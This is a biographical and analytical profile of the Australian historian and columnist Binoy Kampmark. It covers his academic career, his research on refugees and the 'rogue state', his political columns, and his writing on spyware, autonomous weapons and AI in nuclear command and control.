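# Binoy Kampmark: academic career, political columns and writing on nuclear and military technology

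## Education and academic career, from Queensland to Cambridge and RMIT

Binoy Kampmark is an Australian historian and political columnist who teaches legal and dispute studies at RMIT University in Melbourne. His background is in the history of war and diplomacy rather than engineering or the armed forces, and he writes about military technology mostly in commentary on Australian defence policy. His author page on *Pearls and Irritations*, an Australian public-policy site, lists columns on an American nuclear submarine and on AUKUS, the 2021 pact under which Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with US and British help.

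### Degrees and scholarships

Most of the dates in Kampmark's early career come from his RMIT University staff profile, *Binoy Kampmark*. Such profiles usually rely on information from the academic, so they are a good source for prizes but may be incomplete.

In 2001, Kampmark won a university medal at the University of Queensland, awarded to the strongest graduating students, and the Warden's Medal for Academic Excellence at St John's College, one of the university's residential colleges. In 2002, Kampmark received an Australian Postgraduate Award, a federal stipend for students taking research degrees at Australian universities.

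In 2004 Kampmark won a Commonwealth Scholarship, a British government award that pays for citizens of other Commonwealth countries to study at a UK university. Kampmark also held the Corfield Scholarship at Selwyn College, Cambridge, in 2004-2005, and became a Fellow of the Cambridge Commonwealth Trust in 2005. The Trust is a charity that funds students from Commonwealth countries, and its title of Fellow is different from a college fellowship, which is an academic post.

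The available evidence doesn't establish which university awarded Kampmark's doctorate. RMIT and two Australian foreign-policy institutes that have published Kampmark's articles use the title "Dr", but none of them names a thesis, a subject or an awarding university. The Australian Institute of International Affairs (2022) describes Kampmark as a former Commonwealth Scholar at Selwyn College who now lectures at RMIT. This supports saying that Kampmark studied at Cambridge, but not that the doctorate came from there, since Commonwealth Scholarships pay for master's degrees as well as doctorates. The 2002 award, if anything, suggests a research degree begun in Australia, and a doctorate from Queensland or another Australian university would fit the dates about as well as one from Cambridge.

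### The post at RMIT

RMIT gives no starting date for the appointment. Its earliest dated entry for Kampmark as a member of staff is a 2010 media prize. For the years between Cambridge and that prize, the profile lists some commissioned writing for the UK History Channel: a package on the Second World War in the West from 1943 to 1945, written in March 2006, and descriptions for an American Civil War package, written in the winter of 2007-2008.

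Kampmark is probably now a Senior Lecturer, though the profile is inconsistent. Its heading is "Lecturer", while the text below it gives his position as "Senior Lecturer in the School of Global, Urban and Social Studies", one grade higher in the Australian system. The text is more specific, and the generic heading may be out of date. An older Lowy Institute contributor note, *Binoy Kampmark*, with articles from 2015 and 2016, lists him as "lecturer in global studies, social sciences and planning", which would fit a later promotion.

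Kampmark teaches in the Bachelor of Social Science (Legal and Dispute Studies), a degree about law and conflict that does not qualify graduates to practise law. Kampmark's listed teaching interests are broader: the institution of war (war as a social practice with its own rules), diplomacy, international relations, twentieth-century history, terrorism and international law. Kampmark belongs to the American Historical Association, the British Association for American Studies and the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Membership is weak evidence of expertise, but it does indicate Kampmark's academic field, and two of the three bodies are for historians or people who study the United States.

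RMIT University lists eight research projects under Kampmark's supervision, dated from 2013 to 2024. Two are close to the subjects of his columns. *Outsourcing State Violence* (2016) concerns Australia's use of private military and security companies, and *Radical Transparency, WikiLeaks, and the Global (Dis)Order* (2015) is about the organisation that published leaked American military and diplomatic files. Another project from 2015 covers perception and misperception in US policy towards China between 1941 and 1963. The most recent, from January 2024, is about lone-actor terrorism in Australia.

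The other four cover Islam and democracy in Pakistan's constitutional debates, the accountability of non-governmental organisations, building collapse in Ghana, and young Vietnamese offenders in prison, none of which is closely related to war. No title in the list mentions nuclear weapons or weapons technology. A thesis is the student's work, so supervising one is limited evidence of the supervisor's own views. The list is evidence that Kampmark has guided university research on state violence and secrecy, as well as writing about them in the press.

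### Prizes and the work on refugees

Kampmark's first research prize was the 2005 Iain Brash Prize for the best article in Limina, a University of Western Australia journal of historical and cultural studies. RMIT does not name the winning article, and the issue list in Limina's *Volumes* goes back only to 2010. Prize-winning articles on that list include one on the philosophers Georg Simmel and Martin Heidegger and another on London's migrant "villages". The prize is evidently for historical and cultural writing in general, so it shouldn't count for much as a credential on security.

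In 2007 the International Association for the Study of Forced Migration gave Kampmark the Lisa Gilad Prize, for the best article by a young scholar of migration in the Journal of Refugee Studies. The winning article was very probably *'Spying for Hitler' and 'Working for Bin Laden'*, a 21-page piece the journal published in March 2006. The catalogue abstract has no byline and no mention of a prize, so this identification is based on the journal, the date and Kampmark's known interest in refugees.

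The article starts from the Tampa affair of August 2001, when the Australian government refused to let the MV Tampa, a Norwegian freighter, land asylum seekers its crew had rescued at sea. A bitter argument about "illegal" arrivals followed. The article proposes that this argument makes more sense beside an earlier one, over Jewish refugees who sought entry to Australia before the Second World War. The title pairs the earlier suspicion that refugees were German agents with the later one that they were terrorists.

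According to the abstract, the comparison reveals a "subtle process of marginalization and exclusion" that sorts refugees into good and bad ones. A government can exclude refugees this way without open hostility, by professing sympathy for the deserving ones and classing those who actually arrive as undeserving. The abstract also describes contradictory attitudes to refugees in immigrant societies, even those that think of themselves as culturally plural.

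Two episodes in one country are enough to show that the language of 2001 had a precedent in the 1930s. The abstract's suggestion that the pattern is peculiarly Australian, which it hedges as "seemingly idiosyncratic", would need a comparison with other countries. So would a claim about immigrant societies in general, which the two episodes support only weakly.

By then, Kampmark had been writing about the politics of September 11 for some years. The Australian Humanities Review page *Kampmark, Binoy* lists his May 2003 essay "Wars that Never Take Place: Non-events, 9/11 and Wars on Terrorism", whose title echoes Jean Baudrillard's *The Gulf War Did Not Take Place*. In November 2017, the same journal published his article on Roz Ward, an academic whom La Trobe University had suspended the year before over a Facebook post about the Australian flag. The article discusses social media, university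 management and free speech.

### Imperial Germany and the "rogue state"

Of Kampmark's research, his work on American attitudes to Germany in the First World War bears most directly on his later commentary. It begins with *James W. Gerard* (2003), a study of how the US ambassador in Berlin portrayed Germany to Americans. Gerard held the post from 1913 until the two countries broke off relations in 1917.

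Kampmark finds that Ambassador Gerard's view of the Germans hardened as the war went on and often relied on rumour and gossip. Gerard explained German character through the weather, the food and a supposed lack of humour in every German class, in often contradictory vignettes. He also came to hold Wilhelm II responsible for the war and to link him directly to the sinking of the liner Lusitania in May 1915, and later publicly recommended what amounted to a war trial. Kampmark draws largely on Gerard's own testimony, which he examines for inconsistencies.

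Kampmark published a longer article in November 2010 in Diplomatic History, a leading journal on American foreign relations. "'No peace with the Hohenzollerns'", whose title refers to the German ruling dynasty, examines how Americans judged the political legitimacy of the German state in 1917 and 1918. The historian Andrew Bonnell set out the article's argument and its weak points in a review for H-Diplo, an online network of diplomatic historians (Bonnell, 2011).

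The argument concerns the origins of the modern term "rogue state", which in mainly American usage means a government said to defy international rules. Roele (2012) treats the violation of norms as central to the idea in *We Have Not Seen the Last of the Rogue State*, a law article that cites the US national security strategies of 2002 and 2010. The label matters because, as Bonnell points out, putting a state beyond normal diplomacy has in some cases served as a licence for invasion, bombing or covert attack.

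Kampmark suggests that this habit, which people tend to associate with Ronald Reagan's "evil empire" and George W. Bush's "axis of evil", may be older and may have liberal origins. Woodrow Wilson, who championed international organisation, refused to treat the Kaiser's government as legitimate. Kampmark identifies Robert Lansing, Wilson's secretary of state, as a key influence on the president's view of German autocracy and militarism. In his rhetoric, Wilson often separated the Kaiser and the military class from the German people, whom he treated as victims of their rulers. Kampmark argues that this seemingly generous view could become condescending. The argument somewhat resembles the one in the refugee article, where approval of one group also helps to justify the treatment of another.

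Wilson's stance itself had precedents in US diplomacy, especially in the Western hemisphere. The best known is probably his refusal in 1913 to recognise the government of Victoriano Huerta, who had seized power in Mexico.

Bonnell calls the article "very stimulating" and accepts its main lesson, that talk of democratic legitimacy achieves little if it only makes one side feel virtuous and doesn't help actual democrats. After a revolution removed the Kaiser in November 1918, Wilson's distinction between rulers and people should have led to support for the new German democracy, but for the most part it did not. Bonnell taught at the University of Queensland, where Kampmark had been a medallist, which may be relevant to his praise for the article.

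The objections mainly concern the explanation of that failure. Bonnell thinks the article underplays Bolshevism. After 1917 Wilson was competing with Lenin to offer the world a principle of legitimate government, as the historian Arno Mayer had argued, and fear of revolution made Washington wary even of moderate German socialists. American distrust also had some basis in German conduct. The occupation of Belgium and northern France involved real crimes, and the submarine campaign and German espionage in the Americas undermined liberal diplomats such as Count Bernstorff, the ambassador in Washington. Matthias Erzberger, a parliamentarian who had backed peace resolutions, later endorsed the annexationist Treaty of Brest-Litovsk.

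Bonnell also judges Gerard less harshly than Kampmark did in his 2003 study. Gerard, the ambassador, thought that meat and beer made Germans aggressive, but he also understood that the Reichstag, the German parliament, had no effective oversight of the army, which was a sound reason to doubt the system's legitimacy. If this is right, American hostility to the Kaiser's state was more than prejudice presented as principle, and a comparison with later uses of the "rogue" label has to allow for that.

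Frakes dates the origin of the idea much later than Kampmark does. *Rogue States*, Frakes's history dissertation at the University of Virginia, follows the idea's formation from the early Reagan years to the aftermath of the Gulf War, as the Cold War order broke down and American policymakers needed a framework to replace the containment of Soviet power. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Frakes is tracing a doctrine of national security and Kampmark a way of denying that an enemy government has any right to be dealt with, which could well have existed for decades before anyone built a doctrine on it.

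Kampmark's case would be stronger with evidence that officials in the 1980s drew on Wilson's example, or that the practice continued in between. As Bonnell describes it, the article identifies a resemblance and a possible precursor, which is a more modest but plausible claim. The cases also differ in an important way, because Germany in 1917 was a great power already at war with the United States, whereas Washington has mostly applied the later label to much weaker states, often in peacetime.

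Kampmark's work on rogue states does not seem to have become a book. RMIT University credits him with extensive writing in refereed journals and the popular media but names no monograph, so readers have to judge his scholarship by his articles, above all the 23 pages in Diplomatic History.

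## The political columns: outlets, output and recurring arguments

Kampmark mostly publishes opinion columns on current events rather than research. The columns appear mainly on websites whose readers are already sceptical of Western governments.

### Outlets

RMIT University calls Kampmark a regular contributor to the online publications The Conversation, Eureka Street, CounterPunch and Scoop. The Conversation publishes articles by academics for general readers, and Eureka Street is an Australian Jesuit magazine.

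Kampmark's closest tie is probably to CounterPunch, an American site. According to its *About* page, it publishes articles "from an independent left-leaning perspective" every weekday. Small donations and subscriptions provide most of its funding, and it doesn't pay its web contributors. An academic journal's *Notes on contributors* lists him as a contributing editor to CounterPunch, a title that magazines often give to frequent writers who do no editing.

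Scoop, a New Zealand news site, has carried Kampmark's columns since at least July 2009. It is free for personal use but charges for use at work to help fund itself, under what it calls an "Ethical Paywall". Eurasia Review presents itself as an independent journal where analysts and experts can cover subjects that "Western dominated media" often overlook.

Mainstream policy sites have published much less of his work. The Lowy Institute lists only two articles by Kampmark for its Interpreter site, both on the diplomacy of Malcolm Turnbull, Australia's prime minister from 2015 to 2018. Open Forum, an Australian site for policy discussion, lists twelve between April 2015 and September 2025. He also writes for Times Higher Education, but his articles there are about university matters such as online teaching, mergers and compulsory conduct modules.

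### Output and republication

Scoop's dated archive is the best measure of how much Kampmark writes. In June 2017 Scoop ran at least 19 of his columns, on subjects that included the British election, Syria, a European competition case against Google and a mining magnate's philanthropy. Four are dated 7 June and another four 12 June. Scoop seems to have posted them in batches, so the dates are only a rough guide to when he wrote them.

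Scoop published about 240 of Kampmark's columns between late June 2017 and late June 2018, or between four and five a week. This estimate is based on the archive, which shows 20 columns to a page and has twelve pages for that period. The pace has slowed somewhat since, with 20 columns in the 41 days from 15 April to 25 May 2025. Counting pages the same way gives a total of roughly 2,600 from July 2009 to May 2025, though this figure is less reliable because the page numbers shift whenever Scoop adds a column.

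At that pace Kampmark can't be doing new archival research for most columns. He probably relies on news reports, court papers and other published documents.

Adding up the archives of several outlets would greatly inflate these numbers, because the same column can appear in more than one place. In May 2024 Kampmark wrote about a visit to Kyiv by Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state. Dissident Voice's *Latest articles* lists the column on 17 May, Modern Ghana has it on 18 May, and Eurasia Review's *Promising The Impossible* is the same piece. ScheerPost, an American site, credits several of its pieces to "Binoy Kampmark / CounterPunch". Republication widens the readership and is some evidence that editors in several countries find the columns worth running, but it is not evidence that their claims are true.

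### How Kampmark builds a column

Kampmark's columns usually start from something in the news and give his judgement early. One example is "The Merry telegram", which Pearls and Irritations ran in early 2025. It starts from a small news event. In December 2024 the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified US records, released a diplomatic cable from March 1994.

Kampmark next identifies the cable's author as E. Wayne Merry, a political analyst at the US embassy in Moscow, who sent it through the Dissent Channel, a State Department route for diplomats who disagree with official policy. Merry argued that American aid and "shock therapy", the rapid move to free prices and private ownership, were failing the Russian economy and endangering relations with Washington. Kampmark has already called the cable "sharply prescient", which implies a comparison between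 its 1994 warning and the hostility that followed.

The source is well chosen, because an American official's dissent is much harder to dismiss as anti-American than a columnist's opinion. But one dissenter is weak evidence about causes. Some of Russia's own reformers also wanted rapid change, and Merry could have been right about the resentment in Moscow but wrong that a slower policy would have avoided it.

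Other columns are more combative. After an arson attack on a Melbourne synagogue in December 2024, Jillian Segal, the Australian government's antisemitism envoy, said that protests in solidarity with Palestinians should not take place in cities, and proposed designated places away from where Jewish people might go. Kampmark quotes her and immediately classes her with "all contemptuous of any right to protest". The quotation supports the narrower criticism that a protest loses much of its point when the authorities move it out of sight, but it doesn't establish contempt. Segal could reply that she was weighing the right to protest against the safety of a frightened community, and Kampmark doesn't allow for that possibility in the column's opening.

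### Assange and other disclosers of secrets

Kampmark has written about Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, since about 2011, when the High Court in London ruled that Britain could extradite Assange to Sweden. He discussed that ruling in an article for the Analysis and Policy Observatory, an Australian research library. Kampmark stated his position most fully in mid-2024, when Assange left prison. In Pearls and Irritations, he described Assange as a publisher who had revived journalism by connecting "the leaking whistleblower and the scribbling journalist", and called the American case against him a political persecution.

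The main legal point in this argument is fairly strong. Kampmark pointed out in an April 2022 column on Pearls and Irritations, the site John Menadue founded, that 17 of the 18 US charges against Assange came under the Espionage Act of 1917. That Act has no public-interest defence, so a jury would not have weighed what the files revealed against the harm of revealing them. Kampmark also doubts that the American government was acting in good faith. His Scoop column of 8 June 2022 discusses a Spanish judge's summons to Mike Pompeo, a former CIA director, in an investigation of the security firm UC Global. The case concerned alleged spying on Assange at Ecuador's London embassy, where he had taken refuge and UC Global provided security.

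American prosecutors replied that Assange was not a journalist. They accused him of agreeing to help Chelsea Manning, the soldier who supplied the files, crack a password, and of publishing the names of people who had secretly helped US forces. The two sides agree on much of what happened but disagree on whether encouraging a source to hand over secrets, and then publishing them without removing names, is journalism. Kampmark's case is stronger against the Espionage Act charges, whose reasoning could apply to any newspaper that asks for classified documents, than against the separate charge about the password. No American court settled the question, because Assange pleaded guilty to a single count in June 2024 and returned to Australia.

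The Swedish case is harder for Assange's defenders. In February 2016 Kampmark discussed on Open Forum a UN panel's finding that Assange's years in the embassy amounted to arbitrary detention. The British government answered that he was free to walk out and was avoiding lawful arrest over a rape allegation, which had nothing to do with publishing. Assange said he feared Sweden would hand him over to the United States. The later American indictment made that fear look more reasonable, but it didn't refute the allegation.

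Kampmark extends the argument to lesser-known cases. When an Australian court sentenced David McBride, a former army lawyer, for leaking documents about the war in Afghanistan, Kampmark opened his Dissident Voice column of 15 May 2024 by remarking that it is sometimes best "not to leave the issue of justice to the judges". The prosecution argued that an officer can't decide alone which secrets to release. McBride's original complaint complicates his standing as a hero. He objected that commanders were investigating soldiers too zealously, whereas the journalists who received the documents used them to report alleged unlawful killings.

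### Refugees and offshore detention

Kampmark's columns return to an argument from the 2006 refugee article, that governments sort refugees into good and bad ones. A March 2022 column, listed by John Menadue as "The Ukraine War and the 'Good Refugee'", opens with the Bulgarian prime minister's explanation for the warm welcome given to Ukrainian refugees: "these people are Europeans".

Kampmark wrote about Australia's asylum policy in "Posing the unthinkable", which Open Forum published on 7 September 2016. Australia was then sending asylum seekers who came by boat to camps on Nauru and on Manus Island in Papua New Guinea. Paris Aristotle, who ran a Victorian foundation for survivors of torture, had said on television that he never expected the camps to become long-term warehouses. Kampmark thought this showed a lack of imagination. Aristotle had helped design the policy as a member of the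 three-person Houston Panel, which advised the government in 2012 to reopen the camps. The "unthinkable" alternative in the title is to resettle the refugees in Australia.

Kampmark's case is strongest as an argument about foreseeable harm. A government that sends people to a small island and rules out the obvious place to settle them should expect them to stay for years when few other countries offer to take them.

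Both major Australian parties have answered that the policy saves lives. More than a thousand people had drowned on the way to Australia in the years around 2010, and ministers argued that any prospect of settling there would bring the smugglers back. This is a serious argument that anyone who wants to close the camps has to address, but the evidence that the camps themselves deterred people is mixed. Boats kept coming in large numbers for about a year after Nauru reopened in 2012. They stopped only after the government ruled out settlement in Australia altogether, in July 2013, and the navy began turning boats back later that year. If the turnbacks were the main deterrent, the government could have treated the people already on Nauru much better without weakening deterrence much. The two sides disagree about whether it is acceptable to make some refugees suffer in order to discourage others,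 and Kampmark clearly thinks it is not.

In 2025 Green Left, an Australian socialist newspaper, published a report by Kampmark on the Labor government's efforts to revive detention on Nauru.

### Dependence on the United States

In a Scoop column of 2 June 2017 about a visit by Senator John McCain, Kampmark called Australia a "known outpost of American Empire". His language has hardly changed since. In a mid-2025 piece for Pearls and Irritations about the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, he complained of Australia's "obsequiousness before US power".

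Behind the insults, Kampmark argues that Australia becomes a more likely target in a war between the United States and China by hosting American forces and buying American equipment, while the United States makes only vague promises in return. The ANZUS treaty of 1951 gives this some support. It requires each party to "act to meet the common danger" according to its own constitutional processes, which is much weaker than a guarantee to fight. Kampmark applies the same reasoning to AUKUS and its submarines.

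Australian governments respond that the country could not buy comparable intelligence, technology or deterrence on its own, and that China's military build-up would threaten it with or without an alliance. The main disagreement is over the second claim. Kampmark tends to assume that China is a danger to Australia only because Australia sides with Washington, in which case the alliance creates the problem it is supposed to solve. If China would put pressure on Australia anyway, leaving the alliance would be reckless. In a 2022 column on John Menadue's site, Kampmark attributed Australian policy on China to "overwhelming boisterous ignorance", a judgement about Australian officials that leaves open what Beijing would do.

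Kampmark may also overstate Washington's influence on Australia. In Scoop on 16 April 2025, he described Australia's worry about Pacific states forming security ties with China as "directed and dictated by Washington". Australians worried about rival powers in the islands long before their alliance with the United States. Queensland tried to annex part of New Guinea in 1883, largely for fear of Germany. And when Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, pressed Australia to spend much more on its military at the 2025 conference, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said Australia would set its own budget. Australia certainly depends on the United States, but saying that it follows Washington's orders is a stronger claim.

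### Israel's conduct in Gaza

Kampmark has recently written more about Gaza than any other subject. Seven of his 20 columns in Scoop between 15 April and 25 May 2025 concern Israel and the Palestinians.

Kampmark's argument across these columns is that an army which clears people from an area, holds it and doesn't let them back has expelled them, whatever it calls the order. The 18 April column described Israel's "evacuation orders" as a euphemism for displacement and a means of creating buffer zones. Kampmark wrote on 8 May about an Israeli cabinet plan for expulsion and occupation, and on 21 May about a new offensive, which the column's title calls ethnic cleansing. A 9 August column in The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, was about the cabinet's approval of a plan to take over Gaza City.

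Israel rejects the charge, saying that the war began with Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, that Hamas fights from among civilians, and that telling civilians to leave a battlefield protects them. Either description could be legally correct, because the Fourth Geneva Convention allows an occupying power to evacuate an area for the population's security or for imperative military reasons, but requires it to bring people home as soon as fighting there ends. So the dispute is largely about permanence and intent. As evidence of intent, Kampmark's column of 8 May cites Bezalel Smotrich, the finance minister, who had said that week that Gazans would leave in great numbers for other countries. His statement is good evidence about one faction of the cabinet, but weaker evidence about the army's reasons for any particular order.

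Kampmark also objects to armies investigating themselves. Israeli troops killed 15 rescue and aid workers near Rafah in March 2025, and the army's inquiry found professional failures but no deliberate executions. In Scoop on 22 April, Kampmark accused the army of "marking its own report card". Under international law, states are expected to investigate their own forces first, provided the inquiry is credible. Kampmark made the complaint about Australia too, in a late 2024 column on Pearls and Irritations that criticised the slow progress of the country's war-crimes investigations over Afghanistan.

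The columns are less consistent in tone on boycotts. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Kampmark argued in Times Higher Education that boycotting Russian academics would "punish the innocent". A 2024 column on Israel is titled "Starving the funding". The two positions are compatible, since cutting off money for weapons is different from cutting off scholars.

### Awards and reception

RMIT University named Kampmark its "Academic Media Star of the Year" every year from 2010 to 2013, for "public presence" and commentary on current issues. The award is good evidence that Kampmark was unusually visible for an academic there. But a university benefits from having its staff in the news, and the stated grounds do not include accuracy or influence on policy.

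According to RMIT, Kampmark has also given interviews to National Public Radio in the United States, Radio National in Australia and stations in South Africa. WMNF, a community radio station in Florida, credits Kampmark with "much-needed insights" on Assange and WikiLeaks. The station was promoting its own guest, so its praise counts for much less than Bonnell's review, which tested the argument of Kampmark's Diplomatic History article against other evidence.

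## How Kampmark came to write on military technology and nuclear command

Kampmark has written columns on CIA hacking tools, commercial spyware, nuclear-powered submarines and autonomous weapons, but doesn't seem to have explained in print why these subjects are of interest. The interest may have grown out of Kampmark's research on war and long defence of Assange. The available dates can't establish this because they come from only a handful of columns, and an earlier column on any of these subjects would change the order.

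It is unclear whether Kampmark has taken a position on AI in nuclear command. Other people wrote two CounterPunch articles on AI and nuclear weapons that could be mistaken for Kampmark's because of the close tie to that site. *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?*, by the historian Evaggelos Vallianatos, calls for the abolition of both nuclear weapons and military AI. *AI and Nuclear Proliferation*, by the attorney David S. D'Amato, is mostly about AI's demand for electricity and the cover this could give to countries that want a bomb.

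### Hacking tools, spyware and submarines

In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, its name for a set of files on the CIA's hacking tools. The files described ways to break into phones and computers, and to turn some Samsung televisions into microphones. ScheerPost carried an undated Kampmark column on the leak. The site seems to list columns from newest to oldest, and this one is below a column on the June 2024 EU elections. Kampmark probably wrote it when Joshua Schulte, the former CIA programmer who leaked the files, was sentenced to 40 years in prison in February 2024. If so, the column belongs with those on Assange and David McBride.

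The Pegasus column came later, probably between December 2024 and November 2025, judging by its place in the same list. Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. It can take over a phone without the owner clicking anything, then read messages or switch on the microphone. Kampmark notes that NSO "claims" customers use it only to investigate terrorism and crime.

There is good reason to doubt NSO's claim. WhatsApp sued the company over a 2019 attack on about 1,400 users, including journalists and human rights activists. A federal judge in California found NSO liable in December 2024, and a jury awarded damages the following May. NSO's usual defence is that it sells only to vetted agencies and can't see whom they target. If so, it is in a poor position to say how customers use the product.

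Kampmark's AUKUS columns are less about technology. The submarines will carry no nuclear weapons, and he objects to them mainly for the same reason he objects to the American alliance in general, so the columns are weak evidence of an interest in nuclear arms.

### The column on autonomous weapons

Kampmark's fullest treatment of military AI is the column *Autonomous weapons and killer robots* (Kampmark, 2026), which On Line Opinion, an Australian journal of social and political debate, posted on 8 September 2026. It responds to a joint appeal by António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, who leads the International Committee of the Red Cross. The column dates the appeal to "this month", but the UN reported it in August, so Kampmark probably wrote the piece in August and it may have appeared elsewhere first.

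Guterres and Spoljaric warned that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines autonomously targeting people. They want states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict. Kampmark also quotes Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross on why prediction matters. After launch, a soldier may surrender or civilians may walk into the area, which can make a lawful attack unlawful before it lands.

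Kampmark is sympathetic to the appeal but not impressed by it. The two organisations had already called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has been active since 2012. Kampmark calls some of the coalition's language "fairly airy stuff" and thinks it has made little meaningful progress of late. This is fair if progress means a treaty, but diplomatic support has grown, and 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject in December 2024. Russia voted against it, however, and a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the states most likely to build the weapons.

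Kampmark's central claim in the column is that armed forces trust these systems so much that the "scrupulous, incredulous decision maker" has given way to "the uncritical human consumer of data". The main evidence is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to rate people by their supposed links to armed groups. Kampmark takes the figure of 37,000 targets from a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. This is the number of suspected militants Lavender had marked at its peak, not the number the army attacked.

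Lavender is an awkward example for a column about autonomous weapons because it only recommended targets, and people approved and carried out the strikes. It therefore met the usual demand for a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before a machine can carry it out. A ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would not prohibit Lavender. If Kampmark is right about how officers used it, the human in the loop is a much weaker safeguard than it sounds, and a treaty would have to specify what that person must do.

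A Russian drone strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is closer to what the UN and the Red Cross fear. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that the drones were beyond their operators' control and used AI to find fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Moffett calls this the first reported use of such weapons against civilians, though he adds that the civilians were not the target. The strike is therefore an example of an unpredictable weapon rather than one that hunts people.

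Kampmark's other example is the dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, over limits on autonomous systems in war. The Pentagon tried to blacklist the company as a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. The dispute is decent evidence that the Pentagon resents limits set by a supplier. But a government could object to such limits simply because it thinks elected officials should set them, and the dispute provides little evidence about whether soldiers believe the software's output.

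### Do people defer to the machine?

Kampmark's case depends mostly on this question, and the evidence from Gaza is serious but disputed. Officers told +972 that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew from a sample that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The army replied that Lavender is only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently.

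Kampmark blames "misplaced optimism, and laziness" about the system, but some of the blame probably belongs to commanders who knew what they were permitting. According to the same investigation, the army was willing early in the war to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. Under that rule, it would have killed a great many civilians even with a perfectly accurate list.

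The general claim is still plausible. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British jet and a US Navy jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. A Pentagon review later criticised the crews' training for teaching them to trust the software.

Records of how officers handled Lavender's suggestions would do much to settle the matter, especially if they showed whether officers rejected wrong suggestions more often than right ones. A low rejection rate alone wouldn't prove much, since careful officers would also approve most of an accurate system's suggestions. An army could test its officers by planting known errors in the list and counting how many they caught.

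Another reply to Kampmark is that machines might behave better than soldiers. Ron Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that a robot has no fear or anger and can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. If he is right, some of the optimism that Kampmark dismisses is justified. Testing this would require rates of unlawful killing by autonomous weapons and by soldiers in similar fighting, and nobody has those figures. The Zaporizhzhia strike is evidence against Arkin's view, but one malfunction isn't enough to establish a rate.

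Some critics would oppose the weapons regardless of the figures. *Robots and Respect*, a philosophical article on Arkin's debate with his critics, finds the case that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves weaker than those critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. Kampmark's argument about careless officers depends more on evidence, because better training or software could in principle fix the problem he describes.

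### Whether the argument extends to nuclear weapons

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. There is a strong argument that Kampmark's claim about deference doesn't hold for the final decision, though it would matter a great deal here if it did.

P. W. Singer, an American writer on the future of war, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that political leaders would neither hand a launch decision to a machine nor follow its advice against their own judgement, because they are too confident in themselves and voters would punish any who proposed it. He thinks authoritarian rulers are even less likely to give up control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.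 Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, treats the agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus. Singer thinks it came easily because neither leader would ever have considered the alternative.

The Soviet Union is a partial exception. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. Soviet planners considered making it fully automatic but kept officers in the final step. So an authoritarian government did delegate a good deal, but to people as well as machines, and only for when its leaders might be dead.

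Singer's argument is also mainly about leaders, whereas Kampmark's evidence from Gaza is about officers working quickly through a long list. Both could be right, because a president who would never obey a machine might still rely on a warning or a set of options that AI had shaped several steps earlier. Kenneth Payne of King's College London similarly says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that such systems already advise human strategists. Exercises could test whether staff trust AI more than they should by giving some of them false warnings from an AI system and others the same warnings from human analysts.

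Anyone extending Kampmark's argument would also have to address the possibility that less human control strengthens deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The basic logic is old. An enemy may doubt that a leader would order a retaliation that could destroy both countries, and automation removes some of that doubt.

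Even if this is right, a more effective threat isn't necessarily a safer one. Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. An automated threat could support stability by making a first strike look hopeless, or undermine it if a false alarm set off a response that nobody could stop. Experiments can test whether people back down more often when a threat is automatic. The chance of a catastrophic false alarm is much harder to estimate, because it would have to be extremely low and no test could run long enough to confirm that.
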